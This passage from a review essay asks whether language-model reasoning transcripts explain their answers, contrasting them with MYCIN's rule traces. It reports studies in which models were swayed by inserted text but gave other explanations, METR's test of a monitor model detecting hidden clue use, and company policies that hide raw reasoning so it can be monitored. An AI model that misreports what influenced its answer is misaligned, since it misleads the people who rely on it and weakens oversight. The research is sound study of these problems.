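| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, since Einstein and his counterparts were missing from most of the lists. When asked about the omissions, the models mostly gave other explanations, such as Einstein overshadowing other deserving scientists. Averaged over the three models, more than 90 per cent of the replies did not disclose the extreme reason, though Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the plausible one.

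The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues count as many follow-up questions as lists with an insertion (30,000), so they apparently included lists that still contained the usual item. They also describe the models as concealing the influence. In Qwen3-8B, they found that internal activity during the false explanations correlated with a pattern associated with sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear (coefficient up to 0.56). This correlation is weak evidence that the model was hiding anything.

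The results for raw transcripts are better than the paper's title suggests. A user who could read the whole transcript would have found the sentence about Einstein that changed the list. The failure was in the explanation the models gave afterward. MYCIN could answer a later question by looking up the answer in its history tree, whereas these models composed a new reply.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on simple maths problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The maths problems had numerical errors and the other questions had verbal ones, which makes the rates harder to compare.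 But when Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in harder arithmetic, the rate rose to 64.5 per cent.

On the simple problems, the model usually went on to reach the right answer without mentioning the error. Someone checking those transcripts would have found a mistake that did not affect the result. The text had more influence on the harder tasks. Jia and Mu claim only that the text has this influence, not that it describes what happens inside the network.

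### The dispute over whether transcripts are explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a transcript by itself does not explain a model's answer. In their view, a faithful explanation must be sound and include every relevant cause of the answer, though it need not describe every computation. The answer must also depend on the explanation. They suggest testing this by negating a step. If the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.

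They expect transcripts to fail mainly because a network can reach the same answer by several routes at once. In one of their examples, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its transcript. In another, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later adds 13 to the other sides without mentioning a correction. The right number must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

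Barez and colleagues would still use transcripts to communicate with users, but would not accept them as evidence of how a model works without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting the model. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

Barez and colleagues also present the opposing view that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might recognize a disease from similar cases in its training data and then give textbook reasons, which a doctor could use to check the diagnosis. Tooth staining, in Clancey's example, is this kind of reason, because it justifies the tetracycline rule but was not part of how physicians chose the drug. Barez and colleagues reply that unfaithful explanations invite too much trust and can hide systematic biases.

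Both points seem right, and how much each matters depends on the decision. A physician choosing a drug for one child mainly needs good medical reasons, wherever they came from, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt the assistant needs to know what produces its answers.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, doubt both sides' assumption that the intermediate text is meant for people. They trained small models on questions with rule-generated reasoning steps, so that a program could check every step. Some models learned from correct steps and others from deliberately wrong ones, but the training data always gave the correct final answer.

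One question was where a man had worked while at Haigazian University. A model trained on wrong steps cited an irrelevant job he had held several years earlier at a Royal Air Force college, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Wrong steps did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct steps led to correct answers on only 28 per cent of the test problems.

The experiment shows that a model can write meaningless steps and still answer correctly. DeepSeek's training for R1-Zero would not have prevented this, because it did not grade the reasoning. However, Bhambri and colleagues had taught these models to write nonsense, so the experiment does not show that the transcripts of commercial assistants are nonsense.

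METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is more optimistic. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, regards the transcript as a scratchpad. There is little reason to expect a hint to appear in the transcript if the model can use it without writing anything down, but if the model has to write to work the hint out, the transcript should contain some trace of that work.

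The professor's opinion is a hint of the easy kind. METR therefore wrote 131 clues, many of them harder. One was an email exchange containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, along with the information that adding 4 to its solution gives the target answer. METR attached the clues to maths problems that the models could not solve unaided. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. (In a multiple-choice test, a model can land on the hinted option by chance.)

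METR examined 21,272 transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. Only three transcripts plausibly omitted both the model's main steps and any mention of the clue.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. METR illustrates it with an invented transcript for the clue "7 + 8 × 2", in which the model claims to have learned in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. The transcript counts as faithful because it includes the calculation, even though the dream is made up. Under a strict definition, which required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues unusually often.

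METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the transcript and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether there had been a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of the cases that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. It did almost as well with the easiest clues. However, these problems were very hard, so a correct answer without a derivation looks suspicious. It would probably be harder to spot that a plausible diagnosis came from a colleague's guess.

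The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jia and Mu's results support METR's idea that the text matters more on hard tasks, and METR agrees that nobody should take a transcript at face value. METR's case is strongest for developers who want to catch complicated misbehaviour by a model. When people use an assistant, its answers are more likely to be swayed by something simple, such as a suspicion the user mentioned in passing. The model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to be influenced in this way, so METR's argument gives no reason to expect the transcript to show it.

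### An addition to the five complaints

None of the five parts of the rule-trace failure covers untrue explanations. The last part, that the trace doesn't help the physician judge the advice, comes closest, because a physician who doesn't know that a colleague's guess swayed the answer cannot take it into account. But MYCIN's traces were accurate and still didn't help physicians judge the advice.

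An omitted hint looks more like missing strategy or missing justification. But MYCIN left out the same kinds of knowledge every time, so a physician could learn this once and look for the reasons elsewhere. A transcript may mention the professor on one attempt and not on the next, as happened in Zaman and Srivastava's repeated sampling, and the user can't tell from the text that something is missing.

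It therefore makes sense to treat untruth as a separate failure, which rule traces did not have. Untruth also makes the other five failures harder to judge. If a transcript sets out a sensible plan for diagnosing J. Smith, the plan may have guided the answer, or the model may have reached the answer another way. The physician can check the plan's medical content in a textbook, but has no history tree to show whether the model followed the plan.

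## Whether transcripts show strategy or only steps

NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, stored its strategy separately from its medical knowledge. It could therefore explain why it asked a question by stating its general approach and then how that approach applied to the patient.

In question 23, MYCIN asked whether J. Smith was a compromised host, and it answered WHY with a definitional rule about immunosuppression. A strategic explanation, in invented wording, might be: "Once the usual causes of a disease are on the list, the general strategy is to look for anything about the patient that would add unusual ones. In this case the disease is bacterial meningitis, and weak immune defences would add gram-negative rods such as *E. coli*."

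The physician can object to the sentence about J. Smith's disease, perhaps because a test has already ruled those organisms out. NEOMYCIN also executed the plan it printed, so, barring a bug, its description of its strategy was as accurate as a rule trace.

A transcript contains a strategy only if the model describes one in writing, because a language model has no stored plan to print. It isn't obvious how often models write such descriptions, whether the descriptions affect the answer, or whether readers notice them.

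### Sorting the text into elements

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from research in cognitive science. Some are operations, such as backtracking and the backward chaining that MYCIN used. Others are "meta-cognitive controls", which select and monitor the reasoning. One of these is strategy selection, or choosing an approach that suits the task. A child building a LEGO spaceship, for example, might choose between planning ahead and trial and error. The researchers mark the passages where each element appears, both in models' transcripts and in those of people thinking aloud while solving a problem.

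The Decoder, a news site, described an early edition of this work, which covered 171,485 transcripts from 17 models and 54 from people. One task was to design a health-care reform. The human participant split the problem into subgoals, named a strategy, weighed sources by credibility and said at the end that the outcome was surprising. DeepSeek-R1 also broke the problem into parts and reasoned about causes, but its transcript contained very few explicit changes of strategy. In a checkerboard puzzle, the human gave a short argument based on the colours of the squares. R1 listed coordinates one by one and jumped between hypotheses for more than 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before finding an abstraction.

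Those are single examples, and the contrast is milder in the later edition, which has 192,000 transcripts from 18 models and 1,346 from people. Li and colleagues now report that models use nearly every element on the list. Both people and models use fewer of them as problems become less well defined, but on such problems the models' transcripts contain less self-monitoring and metacognitive control than the human ones.

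Two of their other findings matter more for J. Smith's physician. Models most often start building a solution before they have set out the problem, whereas people diagnosing something usually start by identifying the relevant features. When people go wrong, their thinking aloud becomes incoherent and they comment more on their own uncertainty or limits. The models' transcripts stay highly coherent even when they are wrong, so a reader loses a warning sign that a human colleague would give.

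Comparing model transcripts with people thinking aloud is difficult because thinking aloud is also a report. MYCIN's physicians often could not justify their own rules, and a person who names a strategy in front of a researcher may partly be composing it for the occasion. Li and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of text, and the difference between the two kinds of thinking could be larger or smaller than the difference between the texts.

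The researchers also gave the models strategies to follow. For a dilemma, they told the model to isolate the competing positions, then think of possible resolutions, and then trace where each one leads. These instructions raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, while weaker models got worse. This suggests that strong models can carry out strategies they don't adopt unprompted. Supplying a strategy would also give the user a plan to compare the transcript with, which MYCIN's users didn't have.

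### Drawing the argument as a graph

A transcript can reflect a strategy that isn't stated in it. Clancey recovered MYCIN's hidden plan by drawing its rules as a tree, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do something similar with transcripts from logic puzzles. Their software splits a transcript into single claims, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and links each claim to those it depends on. A program then checks the claims against the puzzle where it can.

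They measure how focused the argument is by imagining that weight flows through this graph. Each claim that depends on no other starts with an equal share, and the weight runs along the links, dividing evenly wherever they fork. If it ends up spread over many claims, the argument is diffuse. The measure is:

efficiency = (log *N* − *H*) ÷ (log *N* − log *M*)

Here *N* is the number of claims in the transcript, and *M* is the smallest number needed to state the solution. *H* is the entropy of the weight, which rises as the weight is spread more evenly. If a transcript has 64 claims and the solution needs 4, the denominator is 6 − 2 = 4, using logarithms to base 2. A diffuse argument with an entropy of 5 then has an efficiency of 0.25, and a focused one with an entropy of 3 has an efficiency of 0.75.

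In one illustration, the same model solves the same puzzle twice, once by a focused route and once by a diffuse one, so counting right answers would miss the difference. Efficiency did not correlate significantly with transcript length, but more efficient transcripts tended to contain more correct claims, and their first error tended to come later.

This method is a better guide to hidden structure than a list of elements because it depends on how the claims connect, not on explicit statements of what the model is doing. It still doesn't identify the plan, since two focused arguments could follow different strategies, and a physician would want to know which one the model used. It also relies on puzzles with exact rules, and no program could check a claim like "steroids are unlikely" in the same way.

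### Which sentences steer the answer

Even when a transcript states a plan, that sentence may not affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how individual sentences affected the final answer. They used transcripts from a 14-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each of ten hard maths problems, they kept one transcript that reached the right answer and one that did not.

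Another model sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. These are the four most common:

| Category | Share of sentences (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | 32.7 | Putting a radius of 5 into the formula for a circle's area |
| Fact retrieval | 20.1 | Recalling that formula |
| Plan generation | 15.5 | Deciding to use the area formula |
| Uncertainty management | 14.0 | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier" |

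A rule trace had nothing like the last two rows. Here they make up almost 30 per cent of the text.

To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue from that sentence to a final answer 100 times. They then went back to the point just before it and had the model write something else there, again 100 times. They kept only those runs in which the replacement differed in meaning from the original, since a paraphrase would show nothing. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers:

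importance = *D*(answers when the model writes something different ‖ answers when it writes the sentence)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are the same. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and without the sentence the model gives each half the time. The sentence's importance is about 0.02 if it shifts the split to 60–40, and about 0.51 if it shifts the split to 90–10.

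The natural sentence to test in J. Smith's invented transcript would be "I'll start with the common causes." If the assistant recommended covering *E. coli* much more often without that sentence, the plan affected its recommendation.

Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, were consistently more important than recalled facts or computations. In an older test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, computations cause the largest changes. They explain that a computation can be necessary for the answer even though an earlier plan had already made it likely that the model would do it. Their measure attributes the effect of such a computation to the plan.

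In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary. The conversion gave 19. The model identified the mismatch between its two answers, rechecked its arithmetic and found that it should not have counted the leading zero.

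Someone reading that transcript could follow the strategy, which was to check a quick answer with a longer method. MYCIN never printed anything comparable. Based on these 20 transcripts, reasoning transcripts show strategy better than rule traces do, because they contain plans that affect the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the evidence is narrow. It comes from one fairly small model and from problems it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, where a change of plan could easily affect the result. The plans are also local. "I'll use the area formula" states the next step, but a plan of NEOMYCIN's kind would also state the general principle that made the formula a good choice.

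A user who has only the text would also have trouble telling which sentences matter. The transcripts averaged 144 sentences, so a typical one would contain about 22 that state plans. Bogdan and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out which sentences mattered.

### Whether readers can pick out what mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people on this, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each of the 50 questions showed part of a transcript for a simple maths problem, with one sentence marked as the target and four earlier ones as candidates. Participants had to choose the only candidate whose removal would have made the model write a different target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the target would have begun without that candidate.

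To find the right answers, the researchers had removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model, DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen-3, generate the target sentence again with randomness switched off. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was to the old one, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best participant reached 48 per cent. People did no better if they spent longer on a question, had a technical education or used AI often. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40 per cent of the time. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's text and 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's. The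 Qwen-3 score is below the level of guessing, which suggests that something in the model's text led people to the wrong sentences.

One of the questions shows what might have misled them. James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, 60 metres each, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Another, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," is the right answer. Someone following the arithmetic would probably choose the restatement because it contains the number. But the model could still take the number from the original problem, which was in its input. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, it began a different sentence, about what it should find first.

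Levy and colleagues conclude that readers construct a story about the transcript that doesn't match how the model used it. Their result is strong evidence against reading cause and effect directly from the text, but weaker evidence that readers cannot find the strategy. Participants were predicting the model's next sentence, not following its argument, and a different next sentence need not lead to a different answer. Someone could get the question about James wrong and still correctly describe the plan, which is to work out the metres in one session and multiply by the number of sessions.

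Levy and colleagues would reply that nobody can know what strategy the model used without knowing which steps depend on which. That is right if the aim is to explain the model. But a stated plan, like a textbook reason, can be useful to a physician whether or not the model followed it.

### Giving the transcript chapters

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looks at strategy on a larger scale. Its system, ReTrace, passes a DeepSeek-R1 transcript to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divides it into up to four phases and summarizes each one. The phases are defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. They come from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which found that R1's transcripts regularly go through them. ReTrace displays the phases as nested blocks or along a timeline, and the reader can open any phase to read the original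 text.

Eighteen people each studied three transcripts, one as plain text and one in each display. One task was to summarize the model's main strategy. Two researchers who did not know which version a participant had used scored the summaries from 0 to 2. The median score was 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with the plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters".

The improvement is plausible, but ReTrace had already summarized each phase, so readers could write a better account of the strategy by repeating those summaries. The displays made a more dramatic difference when participants estimated how much of the transcript the model had spent on checking. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 with either display, but as Felder and colleagues acknowledge, the displays showed that share directly.

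Still, the plain text contained the same information, and readers did not extract it. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Of R1's steps on this problem, 65.3 per cent went to checking and refining the answer. For a question about the dates of a medieval war, the figure was 88.3 per cent. Participants were surprised by how much re-evaluation there was, and one pointed out that in all three transcripts the model had solved the problem by the end of the second phase.

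The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was correct. Of the 18 people, 17 judged correctly with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement.

For J. Smith, the names of the phases would not explain much. Nearly every R1 transcript follows the same phases of defining, solving, checking and answering, whatever the subject, so "checking and refining" doesn't tell a physician why the assistant looked into steroids. The summaries within the phases would explain more, but a second model writes them, whereas NEOMYCIN's explanations did not need a second interpreter. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the transcript itself reflects how R1 reached its answer.

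### Explicit plans and planted errors

If readers have trouble finding a strategy, the obvious remedy is to have the model write one at the start. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared this format with five others. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer 140 problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and kept only the 27 it got right in all six formats. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Each of 50 participants worked on three problems, one of which tested whether they could find errors. Participants saw that problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

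| Format | Preferred overall (%) | Reported a shift in the reasoning (%) | Located the planted error (%) | Saw an error in a correct text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 48 | 60.0 | 12.5 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 | 58 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Step-by-step text chosen by majority vote, with the level of agreement | 0 | 45 | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Explicit plan, then its execution | 26 | 60 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
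| Series of smaller problems | 22 | 56 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| General template, then its application | 14 | 64 | 52.2 | 17.4 |

The explicit plan was the most popular format, but people using it located far fewer planted errors than people reading plain steps, and they raised more false alarms. Afterward, 16 of the 50 participants said the plan gave them the most confidence in a decision, and only 4 said the plain steps did. Their confidence seems to have come from the neat layout rather than from success at checking.

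Marking the plan explicitly hardly made it more visible, either. Sixty per cent of participants reported a shift in the reasoning when the format had an explicit boundary between planning and execution, against 58 per cent for plain steps. Both figures are generous, because Lim and colleagues counted anyone who pointed to a shift, whether or not there was one at that place. Nearly half reported a shift in the direct answers, which were supposed to contain no extended reasoning.

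Some of the differences are weak evidence. The preference for plans over plain steps, 26 per cent against 22, is a difference of two people. Each participant saw each format only once in the error task, so the gap in false alarms is about six judgements at most. The majority-vote format is also step-by-step text, with a score attached, but the share of errors readers located was 22 percentage points lower than with the plain version. Either the score distracted them or the results vary a good deal by chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. The gap between plans and plain steps in locating errors is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison needs repeating with more people.

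Readers of the smaller problems located 90.5 per cent of the errors, nearly as many as readers of the plain steps, though they also raised the most false alarms. Structure therefore does not necessarily hinder readers.

The experiment's most important limit is the length of its texts, which averaged 3.79 steps. They are also not raw transcripts, because GPT-5 wrote them on request in a set format. A reader can take in four steps at a glance, so a plan placed above them mostly adds reading. A plan might save a lot of searching in a transcript of 144 sentences, but the experiment did not test transcripts of that length.

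The plans also had little chance to help because the planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, which a reader can find by checking each step. A stated strategy should help most when the strategy itself is wrong. In J. Smith's case, an assistant might decide to consider only the common causes of meningitis even though the notes mention a recent course of steroids. Every later step could be correct, and the physician would have to find the mistake in the plan.

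## What deployed assistants show their users

A physician can object to an assistant's plan only if the plan appears on the screen. With most commercial assistants, the company running the model decides whether users see the transcript, a summary of it, or neither.

### From debugging aid to user feature

MYCIN's rule display began as a debugging aid in LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders expected an English version to give physicians only "a partial justification" of each question. In 1973 Gorry, writing about similar work at M.I.T., wanted a program to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand, and to identify its steps and facts so that an expert could correct them. MYCIN's builders admit that their early display command fell short of this. They made explanation a major focus of the next two years and produced the WHY and HOW commands.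 They kept using explanations for debugging, and later listed debugging as a purpose of explanation alongside understanding, education, acceptance and persuasion.

The blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that reasoning transcripts have followed the same path as rule traces, with bad results. It says that developers wanted to see the reasoning to debug their prompts, and that companies wrongly assumed ordinary users wanted to read it too.

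Some of the companies' own documents fit this account. Google's guide for developers, *Gemini thinking*, puts its advice to read the model's reasoning under the heading "Debugging and steering". *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. It describes the raw transcript as material for analysis and safety research by the people who deploy the models, and advises them not to show it to end users.

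However, companies also said that showing reasoning helps users. In February 2025, OpenAI began showing free and paid ChatGPT users more of its o3-mini model's reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from rivals such as DeepSeek, while OpenAI's spokesperson said it would help people understand how the model thinks. The same month, Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) listed trust as the first benefit of showing Claude's reasoning, because seeing it makes answers easier to understand and check.

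More basically, the comparison with MYCIN fails because a language model writes its transcript to improve its answer. Shortliffe added his command so that a person could see what MYCIN was doing, and the program would have given the same advice without it. MYCIN's builders could therefore translate a rule into English without changing the rule, but training a model to write more readably changes the text it uses to reach its answer. When DeepSeek encouraged R1 to keep to one language, performance fell. A company that wants something readable without interfering with the transcript has to produce a second text.

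### What the companies send, and why

The companies' developer guides describe what they send to other firms that build products on their models. These are the policies in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's guide and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*:

| Company | Models the guide covers | Raw transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 and others | Withheld | Sent if the developer asks |
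| Anthropic | Up to Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Withheld | Sent if the developer asks (sent by default for Opus 4.6 and older models) |
| Google | Up to Gemini 3.5 Flash | Withheld | Sent if the developer asks |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Sent in thinking mode | Developers get the raw text instead |

The security paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026) describes the same arrangement at OpenAI and tests models including the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini also offers summaries, according to Google's Japanese guide *Gemini の思考*, which covers the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, but some kinds of thought, such as images, may come without one.

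If J. Smith's hospital builds its own assistant on Claude Opus 5.5, the physician sees only the answer unless the hospital's programmers change a setting. By default, the reasoning field arrives empty, though the hospital still pays for the hidden text.

OpenAI reports in its safety document for the o1 model that ChatGPT shows users summaries of the model's reasoning. Claude's app puts the summary in a "Thinking" section that users have to click to open, according to Guideflow's third-party tutorial *How to view Claude’s thought process in extended thinking mode*.

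OpenAI has withheld raw transcripts since it introduced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the company's main argument. OpenAI might want to monitor a model's transcript for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This works only if the model is free to write whatever it is thinking, so OpenAI could not train the transcript to follow its policies or please users. It also did not want to show the public a transcript without that training.

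This is a serious argument, but OpenAI grants that it assumes the transcript is faithful and legible, and the hint tests give reason to doubt that it is faithful. Even if the argument succeeds, the physician benefits only indirectly, from whatever problems OpenAI catches. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the transcript had disadvantages, and tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas in its answer. The answer may still leave out what influenced the model, since in Young's keyword count final answers contained words about the hint far less often than transcripts did. But Young did not test o1, and a hint is not quite what OpenAI meant by a useful idea.

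OpenAI also mentioned competitive advantage. A rival could train its own model on the transcripts, which is a form of distillation. In its documentation for an earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek instead offered users the transcript so that they could "view, display, and distill it".

Anthropic changed its policy in stages. In February 2025 it showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but called this a research preview and said it would reconsider for later models. It warned that users would see some incorrect and half-baked thoughts, and that malicious users could study the text to get around Claude's safeguards. It also speculated that a model might begin to hide its thoughts if it learned in training that they were displayed. In rare cases where the reasoning contained potentially harmful material, Anthropic encrypted the rest of the reasoning and showed a notice in its place.

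With Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarize long transcripts. Only about 5 per cent of transcripts were summarized and users saw the rest in full, according to a passage from Anthropic's safety document that a commenter quotes in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Anthropic no longer sends any raw text, and its newer models also omit the summary by default. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse and that omitting them lets the answer start sooner.

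MYCIN's display, by contrast, grew from a single rule to the whole history tree. Some of Anthropic's models may also refuse when a user asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. A physician could still ask such a model for the medical grounds for a recommendation, but would get a newly written explanation.

### The summary as a second text

A physician who reads a summary of a model's reasoning relies on the transcript to reflect what produced the answer and on the summary to reflect the transcript, and either may fail to. At Anthropic, one model does the reasoning and another writes the summary. MYCIN also translated its rules into English, but it used fixed templates, so the same rule always produced the same sentence.

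For an influence such as a colleague's guess, the two reports combine like this:

chance that the reader learns of it = chance that the transcript mentions it × chance that the summary keeps the mention

In Young's study, 69.7 per cent of the influenced transcripts acknowledged the hint. If a summarizer kept a hypothetical four out of five of those acknowledgements, the reader would learn of the hint in about 56 per cent of the influenced cases.

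A summary can also drop the sentence that would have exposed a mistake. In the invented J. Smith example, the transcript included the assistant's reason for thinking steroids unlikely, but the summary left it out. A physician who knew that J. Smith had recently taken steroids could spot the false inference in the transcript. From the summary, she couldn't tell whether the assistant thought J. Smith had taken no steroids or thought they didn't matter.

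A user could easily mistake a summary of a model's reasoning for the reasoning itself. OpenAI gives an example of a summarizer's output for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is written in the first person and begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". It then describes considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm and settling on a short, direct answer.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* offers a rare comparison between the summaries that commercial assistants show users and the reasoning behind them. The researchers recovered reasoning transcripts that the companies do not release. On programming problems, the hidden reasoning of several Claude models was about five times as long as the summary.

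They then checked the content, using problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. They kept only transcripts whose recovered length was within 5 per cent of the length the company reported, which left 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers used language models to look for possible mismatches and inspected every pair by hand. They found mismatches, which they thought were typical of a less capable model summarizing the reasoning of a more capable one.

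In 9 of the 18 Opus transcripts, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The competition problems were already public, so it may have remembered some of the answers. A derivation written after the answer may check or justify it rather than show how the model reached it, so a summary that kept only the derivation would give readers the wrong impression. However, 33 pairs from one competition are far too few to estimate how often summaries mislead people in ordinary use, and reasoning about a patient may be easier or harder to summarize than mathematics.

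OpenAI tested its summarizer before launching o1. Readers of its safety document picked out the figure of 0.06 per cent, which was the share of summaries with inappropriate content. That figure does not measure how accurately the summaries reported the reasoning.

A shortened transcript can still show the strategy. The transcripts that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, of which about 22 stated plans. A summary a fifth as long would have about 29 sentences, enough to include every plan. But choosing what to keep is difficult because a summarizer that sees only the text cannot tell which sentences influenced the answer.

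Sometimes no summary arrives at all. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers report that summaries are often missing just before the model uses a tool, such as a search. A later reply describes this as known and expected behaviour under certain conditions. An assistant that looked up J. Smith's records might therefore not explain its strategy in choosing those records.

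### Who opens the reasoning panel

There appears to be no public log study of how often people open the reasoning panel, and no interview study of why users of ordinary products open it. Fernandes (2026), in *Understanding How Large Language Model Reasoning Traces Influence Performance and Metacognition*, also says it is unclear how people use transcripts to solve problems.

The companies could count clicks on their own panels. But Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain companies release only the usage data they want the public to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford told her that no independent source could corroborate this data. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, combines seven existing datasets of real conversations that people agreed to share. These can show what people ask, but they contain only what the user and the assistant wrote, so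 they don't record whether the user opened a panel.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what readers are thinking. Its participants used one of 20 models for everyday tasks and annotated individual messages with their reasons for what they had written or their reactions to the assistant's replies. The records include the time of each message but not whether anyone opened a reasoning panel. A similar study could record whether participants open the panel and ask what they were looking for.

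Some developers do read the summaries. One person in the forum thread about o3 wanted them for debugging. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, users of OpenAI's coding assistant complain about losing them. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, written when o1 came out, Willison objected as a developer to its hidden reasoning. These people are more like Shortliffe looking for a bug than a physician with a patient. People who post complaints are also not a fair sample, even of developers.

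One participant who tried ReTrace, the display that divides transcripts into phases, told Felder and colleagues that it had revealed the logic behind the steps and how they connected. Another said that trust comes from understanding how the model got its result. But the experiment required all 18 participants to study transcripts, so their remarks don't show whether they would have opened a panel on their own.

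Even complete logs would not show why physicians opened the panel or left it closed. A physician who opened it for 40 seconds might have been checking the steroid inference or just waiting for the answer. One who never opened it might trust the assistant too much, or might prefer to check a textbook.

Researchers could also draw the wrong conclusion from logs about whether the panel helps. Physicians who already doubt an answer are probably more likely both to open the panel and to reject the answer. Rejections would then be more common among physicians who had read the reasoning, even if reading it had made no difference. Asking people whether they understood the reasoning would not show whether the panel helps either, because someone can feel sure of having followed an argument and still miss the error in it. To separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of earlier doubts, researchers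 need to choose at random who sees it and know which answers are wrong.

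## Experiments on long transcripts, summaries and workload

One complaint about rule traces was that they contained too much detail, but Clancey and Southwick did not measure how the detail affected the physicians who read it. A raw reasoning transcript can be many times as long as a rule trace, and researchers have begun to test such transcripts on readers. They have found no evidence that seeing a long transcript helps people solve problems. People who have to read one closely find it tiring, while people who can skim it report about the same workload as those who never see it.

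### Ten problems and three displays

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In one problem, participants had to find the closest parallel to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Two of the options were that jumbo shrimp may not be very big and that good people may lack good sense.

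Each person worked beside a chat window and had to consult the assistant at least once per problem. One group of 187 saw only the assistant's answers. Another 183 saw the full transcript first and then had to press a button to see the answer. The remaining 189 saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers picked problems on which the assistants got five out of ten right, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about five.

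At the end, participants guessed how many problems they had solved. Comparing the guess with the score gives a measure of overestimation:

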